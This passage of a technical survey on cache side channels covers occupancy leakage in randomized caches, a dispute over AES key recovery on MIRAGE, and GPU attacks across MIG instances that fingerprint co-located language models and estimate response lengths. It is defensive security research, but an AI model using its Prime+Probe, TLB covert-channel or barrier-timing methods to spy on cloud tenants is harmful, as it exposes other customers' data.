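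This suggests a simpler design might be nearly as secure. Bhatla and colleagues recommend giving each set many more ways, up to 128, which makes eviction sets much harder to build and needs few other changes to a conventional cache. But the hardware must then search more places on every read. Saileshwar and Qureshi had already raised this objection to PhantomCache, an earlier design that checks 128 places for each line and uses 67% more power as a result.

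## Leakage through the amount of cache a program fills

MIRAGE hides which address caused an eviction, but not the eviction itself. An observer can therefore still use the occupancy channel, counting how many of its own cache lines were evicted to estimate how much data another program sharing the cache has loaded.

### What a count reveals

Suppose an observer owns all 32,768 lines of the 2 MB cache, and the cache evicts lines at random from anywhere, as MIRAGE does. If a victim loads 1,000 new lines, the observer loses on average

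32,768 × (1 − (1 − 1/32,768)¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 985 lines.

The other 15 loads push out lines that the victim has just brought in. If the victim loads 2,000 lines, the observer loses about 1,940. The count of 985 typically varies by only about 4 lines, so one count would easily separate the two cases. A conventional cache that evicts the least recently used line would give a count of 1,000 instead of 985, so randomization barely changes the signal.

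Counting the misses adds some noise, because each time the observer reloads a missing line, the cache evicts another line at random, often one the observer hasn't checked yet. In this example, the observer would count about 1,650 misses instead of 985 in one case and about 3,200 instead of 1,940 in the other, so the two counts are still far apart.

A count of cache lines is much less useful for learning which table entry a program read. Looking up an embedding loads 64 lines of data, whichever token it is for. An AES program that makes 160 reads from four 1 KB tables touches about 59 of their 64 lines, and the total usually varies by only about two lines from one encryption to the next. An attacker would have to detect that small difference and then work out what it implies about the key.

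Neural networks can differ by thousands in the number of the observer's cache lines they evict. A network that reads 0.5 MB of weights would evict about 7,200 lines, and one that reads 1 MB would evict about 12,900. A single count is less informative for networks much larger than the cache, because they evict nearly everything. Reading 4 MB would evict 86% of the observer's lines, and reading 8 MB would evict 98%. To tell such networks apart, an attacker would need a series of counts taken as the network runs from layer to layer.

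Knowing which model answered can also give a hint about the user's prompt, because some services choose a language model for each request based on its content (*PAGE404*, 2026).

### Few experiments on neural networks

Researchers have published very few occupancy experiments on neural networks. The closest example is *MoEcho*, which used occupancy to time the experts in a language model. The signal comes from the start of each layer, which runs a wide variety of code before entering a short multiplication loop. The attacker missed only about 2% of these starts, but the attack works only if the attacker already knows which model is running.

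Other work identifies networks through hardware other than the cache. *PAGE404* identifies which GPU program a victim is running with nearly 94% accuracy by measuring delays in moving memory pages, and applies the same method to language models. *Memory DisOrder* (2026) tries to distinguish network architectures by how often a processor reorders memory operations. Redesigning the cache would not remove either channel.

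*EXAM* (2025) uses cache occupancy on Apple's M1 chip, where the CPU and GPU share a large system-level cache. An attacker monitoring this cache from the CPU could recognise websites and recover the screen's contents from the GPU's memory use. A neural network running on the same GPU might leave a similar trace, but *EXAM* targeted websites and pixels.

The best-known occupancy attack, which identified the website open in another browser tab, is also weaker evidence than it once seemed. Cook and colleagues re-examined it in 2022 and found that its signal came mainly from system interrupts, the brief pauses in which a processor handles events such as arriving network data. Biswabandan Panda, who describes this finding in an overview for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, considered comprehensively demonstrating an occupancy side channel still an open problem.

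### Comparing the randomized designs

Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues (2023) studied that problem in five randomized caches in *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy*, which they presented at USENIX Security in 2025. All their tests used simulated 16 MB caches.

Of the researchers' tests, the easiest for an attacker was a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate. The sender loaded 1,000 cache lines to signal a 0 and 2,000 to signal a 1, and the receiver counted how many of its own lines had been evicted. In a conventional cache, the receiver had to hold about 30,000 lines to tell the two signals apart.

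To fingerprint programs, the attacker filled 15% of the cache and recorded how many misses each SPEC CPU2017 program caused. Over 500 trials, the attacker then used these records to identify which program was running. The hardest test was recovering an AES key. The table shows the reported results.

| Design | Lines the receiver needed | Program fingerprinting | AES key recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
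| CEASER | over 40,000 | worked | not tested |
| CEASER-S | about 40,000 | worked | some leakage, key not recovered |
| ScatterCache | about 40,000 | worked, but less well | some leakage, key not recovered |
| MIRAGE | about 10,000 | worked very well | key recovered (disputed) |
| SassCache | not tested | mostly failed | no useful leakage |

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute MIRAGE's poor result to its eviction rule. In their simulations, the other designs evict a line only when all the slots available to a new line are full. MIRAGE evicts a random line for every new one, even if the cache has room.

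That difference matters most in a partly empty cache, which the covert-channel test apparently used. With 25,000 lines or fewer, the receiver saw no misses in any design except MIRAGE. The last-level cache of a busy server is normally full, so every design has to evict a line for each new one, and MIRAGE's disadvantage should shrink.

Some of the MIRAGE figures are also hard to explain. A receiver with 10,000 lines lost about 90 of them when the sender loaded 1,000 lines, and about 120 when it loaded 2,000. Under random eviction, doubling the number of lines the sender loads should nearly double the loss.

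The fingerprinting test is the closest of the three to identifying a neural network, because it distinguishes whole programs by how much they load. However, the attacker read its miss counts from the simulator's statistics. A real attacker would have to infer them from timing, on a machine running other programs.

### The dispute over AES keys

Chakraborty and colleagues attacked AES by filling half the cache, letting the victim encrypt one message, and timing how long it took to read their own data again. They repeated this for thousands of messages, then compared the pattern of times with the pattern for a key they already knew, and ranked the possible values of each byte of the victim's key.

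They measured success by guessing entropy, which takes log₂ of the correct value's rank among the attacker's guesses for each of the key's 16 bytes and adds up the results. A score of 0 means the attacker has the key, and blind guessing scores about 105 on average. At 32, the correct value of each byte is typically among the attacker's top four guesses, which leaves about 2³² keys to try. The score for MIRAGE fell below 32, and a search on four servers then found the key in about six hours.

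In August 2025, Chris Cao and Gururaj Saileshwar, one of MIRAGE's designers, disputed this result in *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE*. They traced the leak to the random-number generator that chooses which lines to evict. The simulation restarted for every encryption, and the generator began from the same seed, 42, each time, so MIRAGE evicted the same sequence of slots in every run. When they repeated one encryption 100 times, the attacker measured exactly the same time on every run, which could not happen in a cache with truly random evictions.

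Cao and Saileshwar then gave each run a new seed. Random evictions changed the attacker's times by around 100,000 cycles, far more than the few thousand cycles that separated one encryption from another. The link between the times and the key disappeared, and guessing entropy stayed above 90.

They also found that the simulated L1 data cache held 512 bytes, although the paper described it as 512 KB. With a realistic L1 of 64 KB, the AES tables can stay there after the first round of encryption, which means far fewer reads reach the shared cache. But once the seeds varied, the attack failed with either L1 size.

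Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replied in *Addendum* in October that they had used the version of MIRAGE's code published at the time, and that a later revision of the rebuttal reproduced their attack on that code. They chose the small L1 to shorten the simulations, although their figures show a difference of only about 5%. The leak remained when they enlarged the L1 and kept the original seeding.

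They also tested the corrected version of MIRAGE, using one fixed message and two keys. A standard statistical test found a clear difference between the times for the two keys (*t* = 7.1), a difference that would almost never arise by chance. They concluded that the corrected cache still leaks, but left trying to recover the key for later work.

| Experiment on MIRAGE | Evictions | L1 data cache | Result |
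|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | same sequence in every run | 512 bytes | full key recovered |
| Rebuttal | new sequence in every run | 512 bytes or 64 KB | no sign of the key |
| Addendum | same sequence in every run | 64 KB | leak still present |
| Addendum | new sequence in every run | 64 KB | two keys distinguished for one message |

The addendum's last experiment supports a much weaker claim than the original attack did. Changing the key changes which table lines AES reads, but so does changing the message under the same key. A difference in average time therefore shows only that two computations have different cache footprints, not that an attacker who sees many different messages can recover an unknown key.

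There is no evidence so far that anyone has recovered an AES key from a MIRAGE cache with properly random evictions. The fingerprinting test used the same kind of simulation, so it may have the same flaw, but the rebuttal doesn't cover that test.

Both sides accept that MIRAGE leaks some information through occupancy. Its designers never claimed that it prevented all such leakage, and Cao and Saileshwar agree that two cooperating programs can easily use occupancy to signal to each other. The two sides disagree about how much an attacker can learn from a victim that isn't cooperating.

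Bhatla and colleagues used a different simulator to count how many encryptions an attacker that filled the whole cache needed to tell two keys apart. CEASER-S, MIRAGE and a 16-group design like ScatterCache all resisted the attack about as well as a cache that can put any line anywhere and evicts at random. A conventional cache was slightly easier to attack, because its evictions follow a fixed pattern that adds to the signal, while random evictions add noise.

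Bhatla and colleagues also report that MIRAGE is weaker when the attacker fills only part of the cache. That result relies on Chakraborty and colleagues' method, and Cao and Saileshwar ask both groups to reconsider it.

### SassCache: limiting how much each domain can reach

SassCache did best among the randomized designs in both comparisons. Giner, Steinegger and colleagues designed it in *Scatter and Split Securely* to combine ScatterCache's random placement with a loose form of partitioning. Each security domain can use only the part of the cache that a secret key selects, and different domains' parts overlap.

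In the 2 MB example, ScatterCache computes a number from 0 to 2,047 for each way and uses it as the slot. SassCache's recommended version computes a number from 0 to 1,023 instead. A further keyed function, different for each domain and each way, then assigns each of these 1,024 numbers to one of the 2,048 slots at random. Some numbers share a slot, so many slots are never used by that domain. The share it can reach is about

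1 − e^(−*r*), where *r* is the count of numbers divided by the count of slots.

Here *r* is ½, which gives 39%, or about 12,900 of the cache's 32,768 lines. With *r* = 1, a domain could reach 63%.

A victim's line has one possible slot in each of the 16 ways, and the attacker can reach about six of these slots on average. If the line lands in one of those six, the attacker can evict it. The victim then reloads it into a randomly chosen way, and eventually it lands in a slot the attacker can't reach. It stays there unless the victim's own data evicts it. Giner and colleagues calculate that the attacker can observe a line only 0.72 times on average before it lands in an unreachable slot.

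The attacker can keep evicting a line indefinitely only if it can reach all 16 of the line's slots. The chance of that is 0.39¹⁶, or about 1 in 3 million. Such a line has the same protection as in ScatterCache. SassCache normally keeps the same key while the machine runs, because each new key would give the attacker another chance to reach all of a sensitive line's slots.

Giner and colleagues extend this argument to occupancy. They assume an attacker succeeds only if at least one line carrying the secret is fully reachable. For 16 lines of AES tables, the probability of this is below 0.0005%. It reaches 50% only if the secret affects more than two million lines, which would take up 128 MB.

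This suits a small table that the victim reads repeatedly, because its lines soon become hidden. It is less convincing for a program that keeps loading new data. Suppose the attacker fills its whole share of the 2 MB cache and the victim loads 1,000 new lines. About 39% of them land within the attacker's reach, and the attacker loses roughly 380 lines. If the victim loads 2,000, the attacker loses about 720. The signal is weaker than in MIRAGE, but it still shows how much the victim loaded. A neural network too large for its share would keep reloading its weights, so its lines would not stay hidden for long. Neither Giner and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues tested a neural network.

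Bhatla and colleagues' results are consistent with this reduced leakage. The attacker could still distinguish two keys on SassCache, but needed about 16 times as many encryptions as on a fully random cache for AES, and about 36 times as many for modular exponentiation, the central operation in RSA.

Several attackers working together would weaken the protection further. With *n* domains, they can reach 1 − (1 − 0.39)ⁿ of the cache, or 63% with two domains and 86% with four. Four domains could reach every slot of about one line in ten, compared with one in 3 million for a single domain. Giner and colleagues therefore recommend giving all of a customer's virtual machines the same domain, and choosing a smaller share if attackers might control several accounts. Bhatla and colleagues object that a cloud company can't reliably predict how many domains an attacker will control.

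The protection also limits a program running alone on the 2 MB cache to about 0.8 MB of it. Wang and colleagues identify this lost capacity as the reason SassCache's slowdown differs from that of the other randomized designs they built. Less capacity is wasted on a busy machine, where different domains use different parts of the cache and would be competing for space anyway.

### Why strict partitioning closes the channel

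With DAWG, an observer that owns four of the 16 ways has 8,192 lines. As long as the shares stay fixed, its neighbour evicts none of those lines, whether it loads 1,000 lines of its own or a million. In Bhatla and colleagues' test, fixed way partitioning was the only design on which the attacker never distinguished the keys, even with 100,000 encryptions per key.

Designers can also partition a randomized cache. INTERFACE, a 2024 design listed by Bhatla and colleagues, divides a cache like MIRAGE among domains, which reportedly reduces speed by 3.4% and increases storage by 14%. Panda suggests that cloud companies could use a randomized cache by default and offer partitioning as a setting for customers who need protection from occupancy attacks.

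## Shared GPUs and the partitioning they ship with

NVIDIA already offers cache partitioning on its data-centre GPUs through a setting called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits one GPU into instances, each with its own compute units, memory and share of the cache. Ordinary reads and writes in one instance don't evict another's cache lines, so MIG blocks Prime+Probe and occupancy attacks on the cache. But the partitioning is incomplete, and researchers have exploited this to identify which language model a neighbouring instance was running.

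### How programs share a GPU

A GPU has many compute units, each with a private L1 cache. The units share an L2 cache, which is the GPU's last-level cache. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 132 compute units and a 50 MB L2 cache with 16 ways. GPUs also store recent address translations in TLBs. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) examined six NVIDIA GPU models and found that the last-level TLB served the whole chip in all six.

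There are four common ways to share an NVIDIA GPU:

| Mode | How programs run | Which of these caches they share |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing (the default) | in turn | L2 and last-level TLB |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | at the same time | L2 and last-level TLB |
| Virtual GPU (vGPU) | in turn, in separate virtual machines | L2 and last-level TLB |
| MIG | at the same time, on separate compute units | last-level TLB on some models |

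With time slicing, programs take short turns using the whole GPU. This wastes capacity if a program needs only part of the GPU, so MPS lets several programs run at the same time. Zhang and colleagues warn that cloud companies must not use MPS for customers who distrust each other, because it does not separate the programs' address spaces or stop one program's errors from affecting the others.

A vGPU gives each virtual machine its own part of the GPU's memory, but the machines still take turns on the compute units. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found no cloud company that shared GPUs between customers this way. By 2026, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and Vultr did, according to *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* by Jin, Guo and Zhang. The paper adds that MIG instances cannot run graphics software, so customers use them mainly for neural networks and scientific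 computing.

### Prime+Probe between linked GPUs

Machines for large neural networks often contain several GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. A program on one GPU can reserve memory on another and read it over the link. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) found that the data then enters the L2 cache of the GPU that holds the memory, not the one that reads it. An attacker can therefore fill cache sets on a GPU without running a program on it.

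The researchers used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA machine with eight P100 GPUs. Each P100 has a 4 MB L2 cache with 128-byte lines and 16 ways, which gives it 2,048 sets, the same number as the 2 MB cache in the earlier examples. Over the link, a read took about 630 cycles if the line was still in the cache and about 950 if another program had evicted it.

NVIDIA doesn't publish the function that maps addresses to L2 sets, but Dutta and colleagues found eviction sets by timing memory accesses. Most of these sets still worked after the program restarted, probably because the GPU tends to place large buffers in consecutive pages of memory.

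In the first test, the attacker monitored 256 cache sets to work out which of six standard programs was running on the other GPU, and was right in 99.9% of 7,200 trials. In the second, the victim was training a simple neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and the attacker tried to learn how many neurons were in the network's one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The attacker monitored half the cache's sets and saw an average of 5,653 misses with 64 neurons, 6,846 with 128, 8,744 with 256 and 10,197 with 512. The pattern over time also showed that the network had gone through its training data twice.

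This is much less than *Cache Telepathy* recovered from an ordinary processor. The attacker distinguished four sizes of a single layer on an otherwise idle machine, and Dutta and colleagues don't report how often one run would identify the right size. The size was also visible in the total number of misses rather than in which sets they affected, so randomizing the cache would probably not hide it.

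MIG could not have prevented the attack. When Dutta and colleagues wrote their paper, MIG did not work on systems with linked GPUs, and it could not separate reads arriving from another GPU.

The link itself also leaks information. *NVBleed* (2025) measures delays caused by other programs' traffic on NVLink, without knowing what is in any cache. An attacker used these delays to identify which of 18 scientific and deep-learning programs was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%. An F1 score combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect. The researchers also found leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud, where they identified which character a victim was drawing in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with a score above 88%.

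### Why time slices blur cache traces

In these attacks, the attacker watches the cache while the victim is running. If the attacker and victim take turns on one GPU, the attacker can check the cache only after the victim's turn ends. Jin and colleagues measured turns on an NVIDIA A10 shared through vGPU and found that each turn typically lasted about 2 milliseconds and never less than about 1.

A GPU can replace the contents of its cache many times in that period. The P100 can read 732 MB from its memory in a millisecond, more than 170 times the capacity of its L2 cache. After such a turn, the attacker would find its lines gone from every set. It would know that the victim had been busy, but not which data the victim had used or in what order.

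*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues) describes Invalidate+Compare, a 2024 attack method, as a version of Prime+Probe for GPUs that needs no timer. The attacker fills the L2 sets, waits, and then counts how many of its lines in each set have been evicted. In a 16-way cache, each turn gives a number from 0 to 16 for each set instead of a yes or no. The count separates lightly used sets from heavily used ones, but it doesn't help once the victim has evicted all of the attacker's lines.

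Jin and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking the TLB, which fills much more slowly. Each entry in the A10's last-level TLB covers at least 1 MB of memory, compared with 128 bytes for a cache line on the P100, so the TLB's 2,048 entries cover at least 2 GB. Graphics programs still used most of the TLB's sets in every turn, so they also counted how many of the eight entries in each set the victim had replaced.

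The attacker and victim were in separate virtual machines with 8 GB of GPU memory each, a configuration that Microsoft rents out. The attacker could identify which of 100 websites the victim had opened, with an average accuracy of 91%, and could tell whether and where an opponent was lying in wait in the game Counter-Strike 2. The researchers did not test the attack on neural networks. NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug, but told them that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better.

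The length of each turn also leaks information. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues ran an empty loop that was slightly too long to finish in one turn. The loop had to wait while the victim took its turn, so they could work out the length of the victim's turn from the loop's total running time. Repeating the measurement gave them a series of turn lengths that depended on the victim's work.

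The researchers could tell from these series which of 20 image-recognition networks the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4% on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The score fell to 85.9% when a fixed number of other programs were running, and to 50.2% in the worst case when that number varied. The loop reads almost nothing from memory, so redesigning the cache would not affect the attack.

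### What MIG divides

MIG gives each instance its own compute units, so instances do not need to take turns. Each instance also has its own L2 cache slices, memory controllers, memory channels and ports on the network that connects them. An H100 supports up to seven instances, and some other models up to four.

MIG divides the cache by slices, so each instance keeps all the ways in the sets it owns. This makes it more like page colouring than DAWG, and a share of the cache again comes with a share of the memory. Administrators choose from a few predefined sizes, which don't change with demand. Neighbours therefore can't learn anything from resizing, but a busy instance can't use an idle one's cache.

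Gu and colleagues tested the cache partition on an H100. They filled every L2 set available to one instance while another instance read and wrote data, ran programs and managed its memory. In 1,000 repetitions of each test, the only activity that evicted lines across the boundary was a program shutting down its connection to the GPU, which made the hardware flush the L2 cache for all instances. Programs usually do this only when they finish, so an attacker would learn little from it.

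Ramkrishnan and colleagues attacked DAWG only in a simulator, so this is more direct evidence that partitioning in a commercial chip can stop one domain from evicting another's data. The known attacks on MIG instead use delays and other shared hardware, which the isolation argument for DAWG also left out.

### The undivided translation cache

NVIDIA described MIG, first offered in its Ampere generation, as giving each instance a separate path through the entire memory system. But Zhang and colleagues found that on two Ampere GPUs, the A30 and A100, all instances shared the last level of the TLB.

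They used the TLB as a covert channel from a program in the victim's instance to one in the attacker's. The sender might be malicious code hidden in a machine-learning framework. To send a bit, it evicts the receiver's entries from one half of the TLB or the other, and the receiver times its own reads to tell which half was evicted. A read took over 1,250 cycles if its translation was missing from the TLB and under 850 if it was still there.

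The channel carried about 31,000 bits per second in the laboratory, with an error rate of 0.2%. It was just as fast on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service, where the researchers placed three of their own accounts on one A100. When the sender's instance was also training a neural network, the rate fell to about 25,000 bits per second. At the full rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take under a hundredth of a second, and sending a model with 1.3 billion two-byte weights would take nearly eight days.

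The TLB is less useful for spying on a victim that isn't cooperating. Each group of compute units has its own second-level TLB, which covers up to 64 GB of memory, so ordinary programs rarely need the shared level once they are running. The covert channel therefore has little noise, but an attacker also has little to observe. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues could still tell which of six machine-learning frameworks another instance was using, with 100% accuracy. According to Gu and colleagues, such an attack works only while the victim is loading its model.

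Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket for its developers, but the researchers had heard nothing more when they published. Gu and colleagues cite a later NVIDIA document that lists the TLB leak as fixed in the next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100.

### Memory barriers that cross the cache partition

*Behind Bars* describes an attack on the L2 cache itself in Hopper GPUs. The attack uses memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. Gu and colleagues noticed that barriers in one instance showed up in NVIDIA's performance measurements for another. They think each barrier triggers some operation in every part of the L2 cache, including the parts belonging to other instances.

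A program that issued barriers continuously slowed ordinary reads in another instance by up to 3.2% on average. Barriers that the GPU issued as a side effect of other activity slowed them by at most 0.6%, and individual timings with and without barriers partly overlapped. Under the same conditions, one special type of read slowed by up to 0.7%, or about 11 cycles in 1,600, but its timing was much steadier. An attacker who made many such reads in parallel could tell when another instance was issuing barriers. The attacker doesn't need administrator rights, shared data or a shared CPU core.

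Hopper GPUs issue a barrier whenever a program launches a function on the GPU. (NVIDIA calls these functions kernels, but they are unrelated to operating-system kernels.) A language model runs each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, as a separate function. Generating one response with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, took about 19,000 launches. Different models run different functions in a different order, so each leaves its own pattern of delays.

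Gu and colleagues recorded these delays for 20 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They made 300 three-second recordings of each model, using varied prompts, and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. The classifier's average F1 score was 94.3%.

The same recordings also reveal how long an answer is. While the model reads the prompt, it runs long functions with few barriers, and the signal is weak. While it generates the answer, it runs many short functions for each token, and the signal is stronger. An attacker who knows the model can estimate the number of tokens from how long this second phase lasts. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the estimate was exactly right 97.4% of the time.

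Long prompts also take longer to process, so the attacker can estimate prompt length for some models. For others, such as Llama-3.2 1B, prompt processing is too short to measure well. Prompt length and answer length together can suggest the type of task, since a request for a summary usually has a long prompt and a short answer.

These tests favoured the attacker in several ways. The victim used one of 20 models the classifier already knew, and no other program was using the GPU. With two other programs running, the capacity of a covert channel fell from 1.57 kilobits per second to between 0.77 and 0.93. The model also handled one request at a time, whereas large services process requests in batches. With batching, an attacker would see when answers ended but not which user each belonged to. Gu and colleagues reply that customers are more likely to use MIG for light workloads, where single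 requests are common.

The attack also reveals far less than the attacks on language models running on CPUs, which recovered actual text. It shows when functions start but not which addresses they read, so neither scattering the cache lines nor separating them more strictly would stop it. Stopping it would require limiting each barrier to the instance that issues it.

The H200, another Hopper model, leaked the same way as the H100. On the A30 and A100, barriers also crossed between instances, but starting a function did not issue one. Two programs could still communicate secretly on these older GPUs, but the attacks on language models did not work.

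Users have few good defences. They can add extra barriers to hide the pattern, but this slows their own programs much more than their neighbours'. They can also combine many short functions into fewer long ones, but this takes a lot of work and may be impossible if the functions belong to a closed-source library.

Gu and colleagues told NVIDIA about the leak in June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report and asked them to delay publication, but gave no details of any fix for Hopper. It said its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate instances more strongly, which weakens the signal. The researchers also contacted AMD, whose MI300X can be divided in a similar way, although they had no AMD hardware to test. AMD planned to advise customers to follow its existing guidance on side channels.

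NVIDIA's documentation lists MIG as part of its confidential-computing system, which is meant to protect customers' data inside isolated instances, and describes cache attacks in that system as mitigated. Gu and colleagues could not test whether MIG's barriers also leak under confidential computing, because the software that combines the two was not yet available to them.

### Links and drivers outside the partition

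MIG divides the GPU, but its instances still share connections to the rest of the computer, including PCIe, which links the GPU to the CPU. *Veiled Pathways* uses competition for PCIe bandwidth to build covert and side channels between MIG instances. Gu and colleagues point out that PCIe attacks need a victim that moves a lot of data, such as one that is training a model or running a model too large for GPU memory. A model that fits in GPU memory produces little PCIe traffic once loaded.

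*PAGE404* attacks a newer design, NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a 72-core Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module and lets the GPU read the CPU's memory directly. To speed up repeated reads, the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last into the GPU's own memory. MIG instances share both the counters and the driver.

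The 256 counters are organised much like a cache, in 8 sets of 32, and each tracks a 2 MB region. When too many regions compete for a set, one region takes over another's counter, and the old count is lost. An attacker can exploit this as in Prime+Probe, by reading one of its own pages until the count is nearly 256, waiting, and then making the last few reads needed to reach 256. If the page doesn't move, another program has probably taken the counter.

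In tests, this channel identified which of ten GPU programs a victim was running, with an F1 score of 94.5%. But the researchers had changed those programs to keep their data in the CPU's memory, because the counters track only reads from that memory. A neural network with all its weights in GPU memory would barely affect the counters.

The driver provides a second channel that doesn't depend on where the victim keeps its data. The attacker repeatedly causes its own pages to move and measures the delay, because a page has to wait if the driver is busy with another customer's request. By recording these delays for 48 seconds at a time, the researchers could tell which of 20 language models a victim was running, with an F1 score of up to 93.7%. They could also distinguish 25 ordinary CPU programs with a score of up to 89%, even though the victim wasn't using the GPU.

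The score for language models is close to the one in *Behind Bars*, but much of the signal may come from loading the model rather than using it. A classifier trained on one provider's machine and tested on another's was right 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which would be rare in a service that keeps its model loaded for weeks.

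The same doubt applies to *PAGE404*'s estimates of text length, which were off by an average of 4.6 tokens. The attacker timed the program from its start until the distinctive pattern it left when shutting down. The test used 20 prompts and one small model, Gemma 3 1B, which generated about three tokens per second, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about a second and a half. A server that stays on between requests would not leave the shutdown pattern after each answer, so the attacker would need some other sign that the answer had ended.

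NVIDIA does not consider *PAGE404* a security issue, replying that the leaked information is coarse and that customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers object that the attacker and victim need to share only the counters or the driver, not NVLink. The information their attacks revealed, the identity of programs and the approximate length of texts, is fairly described as coarse.

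NVIDIA would have to divide the counters among instances and stop one customer's driver requests from delaying another's to close both channels. Virtual GPUs already give each customer a separate driver, but NVIDIA does not support them on Arm processors like the one in the GH200. Separate drivers may also not be enough. *PAGE404* cites another attack, *MIGraine*, that detects page faults (requests to bring in missing pages) across MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

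### Secure caches for accelerators

ScatterCache and DAWG were both designed for CPUs and tested on them. Applying DAWG to an H100's L2 cache would allow up to 16 domains with adjustable shares, compared with MIG's seven instances. But MIG also separates compute units and memory channels. With DAWG alone, customers who shared those could still slow each other down, and the delays would leak information.

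Other researchers have proposed partitioning specifically for GPUs. Dutta and colleagues describe GPUGuard, which separates programs only when it detects them competing suspiciously for the same hardware. This allows more sharing than a fixed partition when nobody is attacking. GPUGuard works within a single GPU, so it would not stop attacks over NVLink. It also relies on the GPU's performance counters. *PAGE404* notes that MIG gives each instance its own counters, which would make it hard for such a system to detect an attacker in another instance.

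Some neural-network accelerators avoid cache attacks because they use software-managed memory instead of caches. The software decides in advance which data to keep on the chip and when to replace it. Another program can't evict that data, and an attacker has no unexpected misses to time. The accelerator may still leak information through delays if programs share its main memory or connections.

Each GPU compute unit has a small amount of software-managed memory, which can also expose data directly if the system doesn't clear it between users. *LeftoverLocals*, a 2024 attack that Gu and colleagues cite, recovered a language model's responses by reading what another program had left there.

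## ScatterCache and DAWG compared

ScatterCache and DAWG slow programs down in different ways. ScatterCache computes 16 positions for every access to the last-level cache (LLC), even when a program has the chip to itself. DAWG adds almost no work to an access but leaves each program with less cache. Researchers have now measured ScatterCache's overhead in hardware, but most figures for DAWG still come from simulators.

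### Four randomized caches in hardware

Wang and colleagues built CEASER-S, ScatterCache, SassCache and MIRAGE into NaxRiscv, an open-source RISC-V processor. Its LLC had the same dimensions as the 2 MB cache in the earlier examples. They loaded each version onto an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to implement different designs, then booted Linux and ran 23 SPEC CPU2017 programs and six GAP graph programs to completion.

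The programs averaged 290 billion instructions each, while simulations of secure caches rarely cover more than a few billion. Two earlier projects had implemented versions of CEASER and ScatterCache in hardware, but each built only one design, on a simpler core that runs instructions in order.

A processor's clock can run no faster than its slowest single-cycle circuit allows. Designers had expected the index function to be that circuit, so Wang and colleagues first tested the index functions alone. ScatterCache's function reached only 129 MHz when it had to finish in one cycle, while the ordinary processor ran at about 206 MHz. The function reached 243 MHz when spread over three cycles. The other designs' functions also passed 200 MHz once the researchers split them across cycles, which suggested that none of the caches would slow the clock much.

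Three of the four complete processors still lost speed, each for a different reason:

- **CEASER-S** moves lines to new positions while programs keep using the cache. The hardware has to compare each moving line with requests waiting in several places, and this comparison was too slow.
- **SassCache** has a larger index circuit, which pushed other parts of the cache further apart, so signals took longer to travel between them.
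- **MIRAGE** has 75% more tags to search, and it has to read and update them within one cycle.

ScatterCache has none of these features, and its slowest circuit was the same as the ordinary processor's. Wang and colleagues redesigned the other three caches without changing where they place lines or which lines they evict. CEASER-S now pauses other requests while it moves a line, SassCache takes a fourth cycle to compute its indexes, and MIRAGE takes two more cycles to handle its tags.

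The table compares each version with the ordinary processor. Execution speed combines the clock speed with the number of instructions completed per cycle.

| Design | Clock speed | Execution speed, SPEC | Execution speed, GAP | LLC area | LLC power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterCache | 98.9% | −3.9% | −7.1% | +1.2% | +30% |
| CEASER-S | 82.2% | −18.9% | −19.2% | +2.3% | +37% |
| CEASER-S, redesigned | 93.5% | −9.0% | −11.5% | +2.2% | +37% |
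| SassCache | 94.5% | −11.5% | −17.2% | +1.2% | +75% |
| SassCache, redesigned | 101.3% | −6.8% | −14.3% | +1.2% | +30% |
| MIRAGE | 65.4% | −34.9% | −32.4% | +14.7% | +51% |
| MIRAGE, redesigned | 89.9% | −13.4% | −15.5% | +14.8% | +60% |

The area figures are estimates for a manufactured chip, where the cache's memory takes up most of the space and the extra logic adds little. ScatterCache's 1.2% is close to what its designers expected. The power figures come from the FPGA, where ScatterCache raised the whole processor's power consumption by 12%, mainly because of the index function.

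MIRAGE's result differs most from earlier estimates. Simulations with the clock speed unchanged had put its slowdown at 2%. Measurements of instructions per cycle can also hide the effect of a slower clock. On GAP, the original MIRAGE was about a third slower overall than the ordinary processor, even though it completed slightly more instructions per cycle. Its clock was slower but memory speed stayed the same, so each cache miss took fewer cycles.

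### Why the delay matters more than the misses

Wang and colleagues ran every version at 125 MHz so that clock speed would not affect the comparison. Instructions per cycle were 2.9% lower on SPEC and 6.3% lower on GAP with ScatterCache and MIRAGE. The loss could come from the three extra cycles on each access or from additional misses, since both designs evict lines at random.

The researchers added three cycles of delay to the ordinary cache, without randomizing it, to separate the effect of the delay from that of randomization. Its performance was then within 0.2 percentage points of the randomized caches on SPEC and 1.3 on GAP, so the delay accounts for most of their performance loss.

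The SPEC programs accessed the LLC about 40 times per thousand instructions, so three extra cycles per access add roughly 120 cycles. A thousand instructions took about 1,450 cycles on the ordinary processor, so the delay would add about 8% to the running time if the core did nothing while it waited. The actual slowdown is smaller because the core can work on other instructions in the meantime. The delay affects every access, including hits, whereas ScatterCache had only 3.1% more misses than the ordinary cache on SPEC.

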